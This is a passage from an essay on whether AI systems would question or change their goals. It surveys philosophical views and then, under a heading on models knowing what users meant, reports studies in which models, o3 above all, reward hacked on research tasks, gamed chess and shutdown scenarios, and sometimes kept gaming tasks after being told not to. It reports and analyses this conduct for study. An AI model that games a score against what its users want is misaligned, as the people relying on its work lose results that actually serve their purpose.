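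The Ethics Blog (2022) also suspects that Totschnig is projecting human self-images onto future AI. Totschnig makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom's side imagines future machines as versions of today's programs, which blindly carry out whatever task they have. Both warnings are fair, but we can't tell from either what a future machine would do.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees that a machine's goal might change, but for more ordinary reasons. Dennis points out that many programs don't try to maximise anything. Their goal may be *enough* paperclips, and they stop when they have them. A program could also make paperclips to serve a higher goal, such as serving humanity, and switch to something else when people had plenty. And since no program can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, it might alter its own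 goal by accident. Neither of these last two changes requires the machine to discover that its original goal was wrong.

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks argues that someone who makes moral judgements can step back from any motive and ask whether acting on it would be right, and that the answer then affects what she does. A program that learns to maximise a fixed reward doesn't seem able to step back from the goal of earning that reward. Predicting people's moral judgements isn't enough either, since a program can do that without applying its predictions to its own motives.

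Sparks sees no reason to think such machines are impossible, but he thinks engineers don't yet know how to build them. If he is right, a machine won't start to question its goals just because it gets better at prediction. Someone would have to design or train it so that its judgements about what is right could change what it pursues.

### When a model knows what the user meant

We can look for the trickster's combination of knowledge and indifference in current AI systems. A program is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 did it more often on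 the research tasks because it could see how the scoring worked. When METR asked about such behaviour, the models could say that it wasn't what users wanted.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, an independent study on the forum LessWrong, tested OpenAI's o3 and older o1-preview and three of Anthropic's Claude models in four scenarios. One was a chess game, one was based on METR's research tasks, and two involved shutting the model down. o3 gamed the tasks by far the most, often even when it was told not to. o1-preview came second, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

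These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and they don't measure how often the same models misbehaved in ordinary use. Three of the four scenarios were adapted from tests in which other researchers had already seen such behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, also did the grading.

The models may have misunderstood what people wanted. A model asked for the highest possible score might understandably take the score as the whole task. A competitor who found a loophole in the rules might also assume that using it was fair. In the forum study, changes to the prompt could make a considerable difference, which is what we would expect if the models were often unsure what people meant. But misunderstanding doesn't easily explain why o3 often gamed a task after an explicit instruction not to.

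Models may also use some information when answering questions but not when acting. Many people can explain when "its" needs an apostrophe and still get it wrong in a hurried email. Similarly, a model's output after a task may correctly state that its solution wasn't what the user wanted, even if the model didn't represent the user's wishes at all while working. To find out, researchers would need to examine the model during the task, as they did when they found the features for "rabbit" before the model had written the line. Until they do, a correct answer afterwards shows only that the model can work out what the user wanted.

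The motive most likely comes from training. Companies reinforce models for passing automatic checks, and a solution that only fools the check earns the same reward as a good one. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, giving models permission to cheat reduced their other misbehaviour but hardly affected the cheating. So the models took account of what people had permitted, but this didn't determine whether they cheated.

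This explanation is compatible with the models knowing what users wanted, because it accounts for what they did with that knowledge. It also doesn't require o3 to have wanted to deceive anyone, since a habit of doing whatever raised the score in training could produce the same behaviour.

Only the first explanation, that the models misunderstood, would support the gap argument, and only slightly. People misread instructions too, and clearer wording often corrects the mistake. If a machine couldn't represent what its users wanted, we would expect its mistakes to persist however they phrased the request, and we wouldn't expect it to describe correctly what they had meant. If a model can describe this correctly and still acts otherwise, telling it again may make no difference, so its developers have to change how it uses what it knows.
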